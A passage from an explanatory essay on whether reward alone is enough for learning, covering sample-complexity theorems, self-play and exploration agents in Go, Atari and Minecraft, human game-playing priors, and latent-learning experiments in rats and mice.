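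The guarantees return if the learner knows something about the environment in advance. In the room with two buttons, an agent that knows $p$ is at least 0.001 can press 2,302 times and have a 90% chance of seeing a door open. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) reviews earlier methods that rely on such knowledge. Some require the smallest nonzero transition probability, and another requires the set of possible transitions.

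These impossibility results are less of a concern in practice, because few people need a guarantee about the very distant future. A robot that has to reach a charger within an hour, for example, has a task with a fixed number of steps, so the theorem of Yang and colleagues guarantees an efficient learner. The results matter more for safety rules such as "never enter the dead end", which also lack a guarantee, because a thousand safe trials can't rule out a danger that appears once in a million.

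### When good features are enough

Most practical learners describe each state with a list of numbers, called *features*, and assume that states with similar features have similar values. A neural network learns these features from data. Features let a learner apply experience in one state to others, so a good set might seem to solve the problem of the lock.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that a learner with good features may still need a very large number of attempts to learn a task. They consider tasks that last $H$ steps, with total rewards between 0 and 1. The learner has $d$ features, and a weighted sum of them predicts the value of every action under every policy, with a small error. If the error can be as large as about $\sqrt{H/d}$, there are tasks for which the number of attempts needed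 grows exponentially with $H$. For a 20-step task with 2,000 features, that error is about 0.1, ignoring a constant factor.

The difficulty remains even if the environment has no randomness and the learner knows exactly where each action leads. As with the lock, not knowing the reward is enough to make the task hard. The difficulty also remains if some weighted sum of the features picks the best action in every state by a clear margin, because the learner still has to find the weights.

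In ordinary supervised learning, features this good would be enough, because the training examples come from the same source as the test cases. A reinforcement learner doesn't know which states it should be learning about. Those that matter most are the ones the best policy visits, and it can't find them without already having much of that policy. Du and colleagues compare this with several conditions that do make learning efficient:

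- In an environment without randomness, it is enough that the features predict the values of the best policy *exactly*. A small error can therefore make the difference between an easy task and an impossible one.
- If the features predict values approximately, it helps to start some attempts in the states that the best policy tends to visit.
- An expert who demonstrates good behaviour can reduce the experience required from exponential to polynomial.

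In the lock example, the last two help so much because someone who knows the combination passes it on to the learner. If that person sets the lock so that only the final move is missing, the learner finds that move after at most three failures. It can then start two moves from the end, and so on, for a total of at most 60 failures. After a single demonstration, the learner can open the lock immediately.

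These are worst-case results. Du and colleagues say that almost any choice of features leads to a hard task in their construction, but this does not mean that most tasks are hard. The theorem is still a good reason to doubt that a network with good features needs only a reward. The features must be accurate enough for the length of the task, or something else must guide the learner to the right states.

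### Whether the starting model already covers good answers

A language model that starts reinforcement learning is in a better position than a learner at the lock, because it already tends to produce sensible text. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, ask how much of this head start is necessary. They measure it by *coverage*, which compares the base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with the policy $\pi^*$ that training is meant to reach:

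$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is a complete answer. $C$ is roughly the number of answers one would have to draw from the base model to get a good one, so a low $C$ means good coverage. If a base model picks each correct move at the lock with probability ½, it opens the lock about once in a million attempts, so $C$ is about a million for a target policy that always opens it.

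Foster and colleagues separately count the answers that receive a reward, which matters when a person or a slow program has to check them, and the answers the model generates, which sets a lower bound on computing time. They prove that good coverage is essential for keeping the number of generated answers low, but not for keeping the number of checked answers low. In their setting, any algorithm that avoids checking a large share of all possible answers must, in the worst case, generate a number of answers that grows in proportion to $C$, up to a limit that depends on the training objective.

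In their proof, one good answer is hidden among many that the base model is more likely to give. The learner can sample answers until the good one appears, which takes about $C$ attempts. It can also search the model's possible settings for one that makes the good answer likely, but the number of settings to try grows exponentially with the number of features. With good enough features, a few rewards would identify the answer, but the learner still has to generate it before anyone can reward it.

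They also present an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that keeps both costs near their minimum. It draws many answers from the base model but requests a reward only when an answer's features differ enough from those it has already checked. After that, it uses the rewards to estimate which features are good, and draws further answers from the base model, keeping those that score well. Changing only how the model trains, for example by adding a bonus for novelty, can't achieve the same result in a reasonable time, according to another of their theorems. (This one relies on a standard but unproved assumption about hard computing problems.)

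A model can be good at each step and still have poor coverage of complete answers. In the lock example, a base model that is right half the time has a coverage number of 2 for each move but about a million for the whole sequence. Foster and colleagues prove that a low coverage number at each step is sometimes enough for learning. The learner must be able to restart from any partial answer, and its features must predict how promising a partial answer is. It then works backwards from the last step. A lock with an arbitrary combination doesn't meet the second condition, because nothing about one partial sequence indicates whether another is correct. A mathematical proof might meet it, if similar intermediate results tend to be useful in similar ways.

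The definition of the target policy limits what these theorems say about discovering something truly new. Foster and colleagues follow common practice and subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = J(\pi) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$J(\pi)$ is the average reward, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy's probabilities are from the base model's. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy under this objective can make an answer at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the base model, or about 22,000 times if $\beta$ is 0.1. Suppose the base model chooses its moves at random and opens the lock once in 1.1 trillion attempts. Even the best policy would then open it no more than about once in 50 million attempts, so a learner could satisfy the objective without ever finding the combination. The best policy would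 open the lock reliably only if $\beta$ were below about 0.036, and the computation needed could then rise towards the full trillion attempts.

Foster and colleagues designed their algorithms for a simplified model, equivalent to a language model in which training changes only the last layer. They expect the basic idea to carry over to full networks but leave that open. Experiments are needed to find out whether real base models cover good answers to hard problems, and the result may vary by problem.

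## Experiments with agents that start without data

A language model is trained on a great deal of human writing before it receives its first reward, so it is hard to tell how much of its later success comes from the reward. This is easier to study with agents that begin by acting at random. Researchers have run many experiments with such agents, mostly in games. Some became the strongest players in the world, and others never scored a point.

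### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

The strongest early evidence for learning from reward alone came from DeepMind in 2017. Its program AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, had first learned to imitate human experts. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a program, AlphaGo Zero, without human games. It started with random moves, played only against itself, and received +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of each game. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe superhuman performance "with no human input" as the long-standing ambition behind such work.

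After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger version, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but also had human games and hand-designed features. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict experts' moves. It predicted them better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day of training.

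In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). They trained a separate copy of the program, AlphaZero, for each game, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the self-play. AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training, and the leading shogi program, Elmo, after less than two. In 100-game matches, it beat Stockfish 28 times without losing, and beat Elmo 90 times and lost eight. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong.

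### How one result per game was enough

AlphaGo Zero combined a neural network with a *tree search*, which examines possible moves, replies and further moves. This let it get much more information from each game than the single bit in its result.

In each position, the network outputs a probability $p$ for every move and an estimate $v$ of the final result. The search then runs 1,600 simulations, favouring moves that have led to good positions and moves that the network thinks likely but the search has rarely tried. The share of simulations that start with each move gives a new set of probabilities, $\pi$. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that it works well and tries it in 800 simulations. Its new probability is 50%. When the game ends with result $z$, training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

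$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term moves the network's estimate towards the actual result, the second moves its probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

Only the first term uses the reward. The results of 4.9 million games contain at most 4.9 million bits, or about 600 kilobytes. The second term gives the network a target for every possible move in every position it trains on. The search calculates these targets from the rules and the network's own estimates, so they require computing time but no extra reward.

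Self-play also keeps the reward informative, because each game against an equal opponent gives close to one bit of information. A beginner who played only against a champion would lose every game and learn nothing from the results. Every game of Go has a winner, so the agent never has to search for its first reward, unlike the learner at the combination lock.

AlphaGo Zero therefore started with no games to learn from, but its designers supplied a lot of structure:

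- The rules acted as a perfect simulator. The program could calculate the position after any series of moves, list the legal moves and score a finished game.
- The tree search was part of the program from the start.
- The network received the board as a 19-by-19 image. Its *convolutional* layers look for the same patterns everywhere on the board, which suits a game whose rules are the same at every point.
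- The program trained on rotated and reflected copies of each position, because these make no difference in Go.
- The training procedure matched the opponents. A new version took over the self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best.

Some experiments in the AlphaGo Zero paper suggest how much this structure contributed. The fully trained program had an Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, of 5,185. Its network alone, choosing moves without any search, was rated 3,055. If the Elo scale holds over so large a gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Silver and colleagues also trained several network designs on the same self-play games, and the new design was about 1,200 Elo points stronger than the one in the program that beat Lee. An earlier program, RLGO, also learned from self-play to predict the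 winner, but it used a weighted sum of small patterns of stones and reached only a weak amateur level.

### Was the slate blank?

The researchers described AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa* (from a blank slate). Marcus (2018) disputes this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*. He treats an agent's abilities as a function of its innate algorithms, its innate ways of representing information, its innate knowledge, and its experience. A true blank slate would have minimal innate algorithms and no innate representations or knowledge. AlphaGo Zero was built with a search algorithm, a representation of the board, and knowledge of the rules, so he concludes that it demonstrates the power of "building in the right stuff to begin with".

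Marcus compares AlphaGo Zero with a DeepMind agent from 2015 that learned Atari video games from the screen, the score and the joystick controls. That agent had no rules and no tree search, so it was closer to a blank slate. He assumes that it could not have learned to play Go at the highest level, and infers that the extra structure explains part of AlphaGo Zero's success. The assumption is plausible, but he cites no experiment that tests it. He also speculates that DeepMind tried this and did not report the failure.

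In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues draw a different lesson from AlphaZero. Researchers had long studied openings, tactics, shape and endgames in Go as separate problems, each with its own objective, and had found the results hard to combine. With a single reward for winning, AlphaZero learned to handle all of these, along with some things nobody had managed to formalise, such as balancing influence against territory. In chess, the same method produced different abilities because the game required them.

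These two readings are compatible, because Silver and colleagues describe the goal the designers had to specify, while Marcus describes what the learner needed to reach it. AlphaZero weakens part of Marcus's case, because it dropped the rotations and reflections and still won 60 of 100 games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. It also succeeded at chess, although its network suits chess less well than Go, since a pawn's options depend on its row and a queen can cross the board in one move. It is harder to answer Marcus's warning about scope, that structure that is enough for two-player games in which both sides see everything may not be enough for other tasks.

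### What MuZero removed and what it kept

Marcus predicted that DeepMind would probably do worse if it removed more of the human knowledge from its programs. He also expected that a system for both board games and Atari would need more built-in machinery than a system for either alone. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) tested both predictions with a program called MuZero in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*.

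AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the next position, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero's search uses a learned model instead. One part of the model turns what the agent observes into an internal state. Another predicts the next state and the reward from that state and a possible action. A third predicts good moves and the final result from any internal state. The model is trained only to predict rewards, moves and results, so its internal state doesn't have to resemble a board.

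MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. Marcus's prediction about the rules was wrong, because a program can learn a game's rules well enough to plan with them at a superhuman level.

MuZero kept AlphaZero's tree search, its self-play for board games and nearly the same network design. It also received the legal moves for the actual position, but not for the hypothetical positions in its search, and the game environment still enforced the rules. Some human knowledge remained in the design. For chess, the designers gave the network the last 100 positions instead of eight so that it could predict draws correctly.

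The search helped less in Atari than in Go, where longer searches kept improving play. But when Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the search-based training with Q-learning in Ms. Pac-Man, the agent learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. The experiments therefore support Marcus's claim about the value of built-in search more than his claim about the rules.

MuZero also used 20 billion frames of experience for each Atari game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A version that reused its old experience used only 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, and reached a median score of 731%. But on Montezuma's Revenge, the full version scored 0, the same as random play, while the human tester scored 4,753.

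### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a maze of rooms, collecting keys and avoiding skulls, lasers and vanishing bridges. Even a perfect player can go hundreds of steps between rewards. The agent has no opponent that improves alongside it, and a game can end without any reward.

Early neural-network agents couldn't reliably leave the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge. Burda, Edwards and colleagues point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) that lack of exploration may not have been the only cause. A random agent picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million, so an agent trained for billions of steps will receive some rewards. Several later agents reached about 2,500 points without any special method of exploration. Scoring much higher requires a longer sequence of correct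 actions, and the chance of finding one by random exploration falls exponentially with its length.

#### Rewarding novelty

One remedy is to add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. If the agent has visited state $s$ a total of $n(s)$ times, the bonus might be $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$, which is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. In a video game, the exact same screen rarely appears twice, so *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaces the count with a *pseudo-count*, an estimate based on a statistical model's measure of how familiar the screen is. An agent with this bonus explored 15 rooms.

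Burda and colleagues measure novelty with two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to reproduce its output on the screens the agent sees. The second network makes larger errors on new screens than on familiar ones, so its error can serve as the bonus. After about two billion frames, their agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same kind of agent without the bonus. In a separate test, agents received the novelty bonus without the game's own reward, and four out of five runs still reached a best return of 6,700. The agents had to collect keys to see new rooms, and collecting keys scored points.

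These agents were still maximising a reward, but one that the researchers had designed to encourage exploration. Such a reward could encourage the wrong kind of exploration. An agent given an alternative bonus, for errors in predicting the next screen, moved back and forth between two rooms because deliberate randomness in the controls made each crossing unpredictable. The two-network bonus avoided that problem but led agents to keep jumping over a moving skull. It also did little for long-term planning. The first level has six doors but only four single-use keys. To finish the level, a player must save two keys for the last two doors and give up the quick reward for opening others, which the agents rarely did.

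Comparisons between published scores can exaggerate progress in exploration, because the underlying agents also improved. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) added different bonuses to the same strong base agent. The older pseudo-count bonus did about as well as the newer ones and reached 5,000 points within 200 million frames.

#### One demonstration

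Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, used one recorded game to make the rewards easier to find. Their agent starts each training game from a state in the recording, where the reward is closer than at the beginning. It learns from the ordinary reward rather than by copying the recorded actions. Starting near the end makes the combination lock easy in the same way. In a simple test environment, this method reduced the learning time from exponential to quadratic in the number of states between rewards. The agent scored 74,500 in Montezuma's Revenge.

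The method requires a skilled player and a simulator that can restore a saved state. According to Burda and colleagues, the demonstration methods of that period also benefited because the game had no randomness, so a fixed sequence of actions always had the same result.

#### Go-Explore

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, reached high scores without a demonstration. They think earlier agents failed for two main reasons. The agents forgot how to get back to promising places, and the random actions they used for exploration often stopped them from getting there. Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places and repeats four steps:

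1. Choose a place from the archive, favouring the more promising ones.
2. Return there by restoring the saved state of the simulator.
3. Explore from there with random actions.
4. Add any new places to the archive, and keep the better route if a known place turns up again.

The program shrinks each image until similar screens look identical, and it treats identical images as the same place. A second phase uses the best routes as demonstrations to train a policy that can handle randomness.

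Without game-specific knowledge, Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge. When Ecoffet and colleagues defined places by the room, the player's coordinates, the level and the keys, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. In Pitfall, a similar game, adding the room and coordinates raised the average from 6,954 to 102,571. The reward was the same in both versions, so the improvement came from telling the agent which differences between screens mattered.

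Go-Explore also worked on a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on the correct shelf. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, found no reward in a billion frames. An agent with a novelty bonus and Go-Explore's description of places also found none, although it had 50 times as much experience as Go-Explore's exploration phase. Go-Explore therefore benefited from remembering places and returning to them, not just from how it described them. After the second phase, the arm succeeded in 99% of trials. But a physical robot can't jump back to an earlier state of the world, so it would have to explore in simulation or learn how to return.

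### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* is the best-known case against hand-built knowledge. He draws the lesson from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers began by building their own understanding into their programs. This helped at first, but progress eventually stalled. Sutton identifies search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. He wants designers to build in general ways of discovering things rather than what people have already discovered.

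Marcus therefore classifies tree search as innate structure, while Sutton considers it one of the general methods that should replace human knowledge. Their disagreement is easier to assess if we separate knowledge of a domain from general structure. The value of a knight is knowledge of chess. Tree search can be useful for any problem in which an agent can predict the results of its actions, and an archive of visited places can be useful in any large maze. Convolution is also fairly general, because it helps wherever the same pattern can appear in different positions.

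The experiments with Go strongly support Sutton's view of domain knowledge. AlphaGo Zero defeated programs that had learned from human games, and MuZero did not need the rules for its search. But in Montezuma's Revenge, a little domain knowledge multiplied Go-Explore's score by about 40. One likely reason is that human games of Go push a program towards playing like a human, while a description of rooms and keys leaves the agent free to find its own route. Sutton could reply that his lesson is about the long run, and that a better general method may eventually make the description unnecessary. But that does little to help a designer whose robot has to learn with the computers and experience available now.

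### Learning rules discovered by machine

AlphaZero and MuZero still used learning rules written by people. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) used a machine to find the rule. A second network, the *meta-network*, receives an agent's recent predictions, actions and rewards and calculates targets for the agent's next update. Some of the predictions have no fixed meaning, so their use can be learned. Training adjusts the meta-network so that agents that follow its targets earn more reward.

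The researchers developed one such rule with about 600 million steps in each of 57 Atari games. It outperformed every existing hand-designed rule on those games. It also did better than several leading algorithms on sets of games they had not used to develop it, which is stronger evidence that the rule is general.

People still chose the games, the networks and the form the rule could take. The choice of games mattered, because a rule discovered in simple grid worlds did much worse on Atari. An agent that uses the Atari rule in an unfamiliar game starts without data from that game, but its learning rule came from about 34 billion steps of other agents' experience. Marcus had argued that evolution is a way of building in prior knowledge rather than an alternative to it. By that standard, the discovered rule is also prior knowledge, even though it was learned from reward rather than written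 by hand.

### Minecraft and walking robots

Minecraft is a harder test of exploration than most Atari games, because each new game takes place in a different, very large world. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and smelt the iron to make a better pickaxe. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues report in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025) that their agent, Dreamer, learned to do this without human demonstrations. It had 100 million steps of experience, or about 58 days of play at normal speed.

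In each game, Dreamer received +1 the first time it obtained each of the 12 items leading up to and including a diamond. This reward is fairly sparse, but the agent can learn from it which intermediate items matter. The designers also made blocks quicker to break, because an agent that acts partly at random seldom holds down one button long enough.

Dreamer learns a model that predicts both images and rewards, and trains inside it. Across a range of tasks, performance fell much further when the researchers stopped the model from learning from images than when they stopped it from learning from rewards and values. So the reward defined Dreamer's goal, but most of what Dreamer learned about its world came from images.

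Robots can learn much faster with a dense reward. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies for two humanoid robots in 15 minutes on a single graphics card. They used a short reward function and ran thousands of simulated robots at once, with rough ground, random pushes and varying physical properties. They then used the policies on real robots. The policies started from scratch, but the simulator supplied the physics, and the designers chose the variations that prepared the policies for the real world.

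A dense reward brings back the problem of writing a reward that measures the right thing, and a robot that learns quickly can also learn the wrong behaviour quickly.

The table compares the main experiments. Their units of experience differ, so the amounts are not directly comparable.

| Agent and task | Reward | Experience | Main structure supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | Win or loss at the end | 4.9 million games in three days | Rules, tree search, board-shaped network, symmetries, self-play |
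| AlphaZero, chess, shogi and Go | Win, draw or loss at the end | 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions for each game | Rules, tree search, board-shaped network, self-play |
| MuZero, Atari | Game score | 20 billion frames per game | Tree search, image network, a design for learning a model |
| Two-network novelty bonus, Montezuma's Revenge | Game score and novelty | 2 billion frames | Definition of novelty |
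| Go-Explore, simulated robot arm | Object on the correct shelf | About 20 million frames to explore, then further training | Archive, restorable simulator, description of places |
| Discovered learning rule, Atari | Game score | 600 million steps in each of 57 games to find the rule | Choice of games, networks and form of the rule |
| Dreamer, Minecraft | 12 items, each rewarded once a game | 100 million steps | A design for learning a model, list of items, faster block breaking |
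| Humanoid walking | Short formula with feedback on every step | 15 minutes with thousands of simulated robots | Physics simulator, chosen variations |

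## Experiments on people and animals

The agents that mastered Atari games played each one for weeks or years of game time. People usually make progress in an unfamiliar game within minutes, but they already know what ladders and keys are for. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much such knowledge helps by keeping the rules and reward of one game fixed and changing mainly what players could recognise.

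### One game with different pictures

In the game, the player moves a small figure across platforms and ladders, picks up a key and takes it to a door. The problem resembles Montezuma's Revenge. The only reward is +1 for reaching the door with the key, which ends the game. Touching an angry pink creature, landing on spikes or falling off the lowest platform sends the player back to the start.

Dubey and colleagues recruited players online and asked them to finish the game as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, without telling them the goal. A different group of 120 people played each version. Players had up to 30 minutes and earned $1 for finishing. The table gives the averages.

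| Version | Minutes | Deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ordinary-looking ladders that need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space textured like the platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
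| Textured space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of this visual knowledge masked at once | about 20 | about 40 | about 27,000 |

With the original pictures, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. When the key and door were both drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. Nobody had told either group what earned the reward, so the first group must have worked it out from the pictures and what they already knew about keys.

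Plain blocks still stand out from the background, and players seem to have treated them as places worth trying. When decoys covered every space on the platforms, the average time rose from 4.3 to 7.7 minutes. Players also relied on things that looked alike to behave alike. In the version with textured empty space, a player who had stood on one platform could recognise the others, but when every platform looked different, players had to discover each one separately.

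Knowledge of physics and controls mattered too, though less. Turning the game on its side, so that the figure fell sideways, raised the average time to about three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys. Players of the hardest version in the table, which kept the original gravity and controls, took about 11 times as long as those who saw the original pictures, although the reward was the same.

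### People and an agent on a smaller game

The full game was too hard for the learning agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues compared people with an agent on a smaller game, in which a robot has to reach a princess. Forty people finished it in just under a minute on average, with about 3,000 actions. (A held key must count as many actions per second.) Another forty played a version with unfamiliar textures and needed about two minutes and 6,500 actions. The agent, which had a curiosity bonus, needed about 4 million actions for either version, roughly 1,300 times as many as people needed with the original textures and 600 times as many as they needed with the unfamiliar ones.

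The remaining 600-fold gap reflects prior knowledge as well as general learning ability. People who saw the strange textures still knew that things fall, that the left arrow usually means left and that a game has a goal. The agent had to learn all this while learning to interpret the screen. The comparison covers only one curiosity-driven algorithm, and the agent's reported results for the masked versions of this game average only the successful runs. A standard algorithm without the curiosity bonus did not come close to finishing in 10 million steps.

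The agent also had a prior. Masking the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the places where the figure could stand made no significant difference to the agent, but it took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues think it slowed down because its convolutional network detects the same patterns everywhere on the screen.

The researchers ran these tests on the agent to check whether the masked screens were just more complicated. The results suggest that most of them were no harder for a learner without human knowledge. Clutter could still slow people down, since a crowded screen may strain a person's attention without affecting a network in the same way.

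Human priors can also hurt performance. In another small game, rewards were hidden in the empty space between the robot and the princess. Thirty people assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Learned or innate knowledge

The experiment shows that adults use prior knowledge, but not where they got it. Some of it must be learned, such as the fact that keys open doors. Dubey and colleagues point out that babies seem to expect objects to hold together by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months. They do not recognise individual objects quickly, or tell a safe step from a cliff, until about 18 months or later. The knowledge that develops earliest was also the most useful in the game.

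That match is suggestive but weak. It involves only four kinds of knowledge, and the last two were about equally useful, so a random order would fit at least one time in twelve. Knowledge that develops early is also not necessarily innate, because a two-month-old baby has already spent many hours looking at things.

The 20-minute average for the hardest version is less reliable than the other times and probably makes that version look easier than it was. Players had at most 30 minutes, and so many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the payment to $2.25. Those who finished were probably more patient or more skilful than those who left. Suppose 120 people finished in 20 minutes on average, and another 60 who gave up would have needed 40. The average for all 180 would be about 27 minutes. Many of those who finished said they had managed only by memorising the game.

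### Rats in an unrewarded maze

Players may have gained their knowledge from rewards earlier in life. Psychologists in California had run experiments on rats to test whether animals need reward to learn at all.

Hugh Blodgett reported the first experiment on what he called *latent learning* in 1929. Hungry rats ran through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end from the first day. Another group found no food in the maze for six days and was fed later in their home cages. This second group's wrong turns hardly decreased over those six days, but fell abruptly after the rats first found food on the seventh. Blodgett concluded that they had been learning the maze all along without showing it.

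Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published a larger version in 1930. One group of rats always found food, one never did, and a third found food only from the eleventh day. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that the third group did as well as the first by day 12, after a single reward. One meal is unlikely to have taught them which way to turn at every junction. *Tell me why* reports that the third group even became faster than the first.

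The conclusion is still disputed. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and objected to the common statement that these experiments prove reinforcement is unnecessary for learning. He also rejected the claim that behavioural theories could not explain the results. As one possible explanation, *Tell me why* suggests that getting out of the maze was a small reward for the rats that never found food, which improved only a little.

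A later experiment by Karn and Munn helps to test that suggestion. As *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes, one group of rats explored a maze for five days and left it each time they reached the place where food would later be. Another group explored for just as long, but the experimenters took them out from wherever they were. Both groups later learned the route to food faster than rats that had not explored, and the first group learned fastest.

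If leaving the maze is rewarding, that could explain why the first group did best. It doesn't explain why the second group beat the rats that had not explored, because leaving from arbitrary places would not have rewarded the route to the food. The second group must have learned something about the maze that helped them once food appeared.

The rats may have learned less than a full map. In the 1940s, Tolman trained rats on a winding path to food and then blocked the path to see whether they would choose a direct route. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that the rats' apparent ability to find shortcuts rarely replicates. This is compatible with latent learning, since a rat can know where each passage leads without being able to work out a new route across open space.

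### How a reward theorist can explain latent learning

A reinforcement learner can also benefit from exploring an empty maze, provided that it learns something besides the value of its actions. Menezes and colleagues use a *successor representation*, which records how often the agent can expect to visit each place after taking an action. Let $M(s,a,s')$ be the expected number of later visits to place $s'$ after action $a$ in place $s$, with more distant visits discounted. The value of the action is then

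$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M(s,a,s')\,R(s')$$

The agent can learn $M$ by moving around, even if the reward $R$ is 0 everywhere. For example, an agent might always walk forward along a corridor where food will later appear three steps from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first step has an $M$ of 0.81 for the food's location. That step's value is 0 while the corridor is empty. When the agent finds food worth 5, it only has to change one entry in $R$, and the value of the first step immediately becomes 4.05. A simple Q-learner that starts with estimates of 0 would at first raise only the value of the last step, and would need two more runs to raise the value of the first.

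Menezes and colleagues gave their agents 50 trials without reward, then 50 with a reward of 5 at the goal, in an open grid and in a copy of Tolman's maze. In both, agents that had explored beforehand learned the rewarded task faster than those that had not. Agents whose unrewarded trials ended at the future goal had a further advantage, as Karn and Munn's rats did. A comparison agent that learned a model of the maze in another way did not, so that advantage depends on how an agent represents what it has explored.

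The simulation also depended on the researchers' choices. The agents learned the task only if their training included replayed steps from the goal to itself. In one version, a pre-trained image network helped the agents recognise places, so not all of their knowledge came from exploring the maze.

This model answers the claim that reinforcement learning cannot account for latent learning, but its agent learns the layout through prediction, without reward. Reward explains why the rat later uses its knowledge of the maze, but not how it acquired that knowledge.

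Another possible answer is that rats find exploration rewarding in itself, much as some game-playing agents receive a bonus for novelty. This is plausible because rats are curious. But the explanation needs an independent measure of the reward, or a theorist could invoke curiosity whenever an animal learned without food. It is also incomplete, because a reward for novelty explains why a rat enters an unfamiliar passage but not how it remembers where the passage leads.

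### Mice that looked without being rewarded

An experiment with mice makes it harder to attribute the learning to a hidden reward. In *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025) held mice's heads still while the animals ran on a floating ball through virtual corridors, whose walls were covered with photographic textures such as leaves or circles. Some mice were thirsty and could get water in one of two corridors. Others ran through the same corridors for similar periods but were not thirsty and received no water.

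Zhong and colleagues recorded between about 20,000 and 90,000 neurons at a time in the brain's visual areas. In the rewarded mice, more neurons began to respond differently to the two textures, especially in areas towards the middle of the brain. Similar changes occurred in the unrewarded mice, but not in mice that had seen only striped walls. If the researchers had studied only the rewarded mice, the changes would have looked like an effect of reward, because they appeared as the mice learned the task.

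Zhong and colleagues did find one signal that appeared only in mice trained with water as a reward. In areas further forward, a group of neurons became more active as the mouse approached expected water and stopped when the water came.

They then tested whether seeing corridors without reward helped mice learn a rewarded task later. Eleven mice spent ten days running through textured corridors, seven ran through striped ones, and five did neither. All 23 then trained for five days on a task in which only one of two textured corridors provided water. On the first day that they had to lick to get the water, the mice that had already seen the textures began to tell the corridors apart, while the other groups did not. One mouse stopped licking in the corridor without water after about ten trials.

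The mice in the striped corridors are an important control because they had also been running in virtual reality, so any pleasure in running should have helped them as well. The mice also had very little choice, since the corridor moved at a fixed speed whenever they ran fast enough and they could not turn into another one. Even if they enjoyed looking at the textures, there was hardly any behaviour for that enjoyment to reinforce.

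The groups were small, and all three could distinguish the corridors well by the fifth day. Earlier exposure to the textures therefore made learning faster but was not essential. The mice also needed the water to learn which corridor to lick in, since they could not have learned this by looking alone.

### Innate behaviour and the size of the genome

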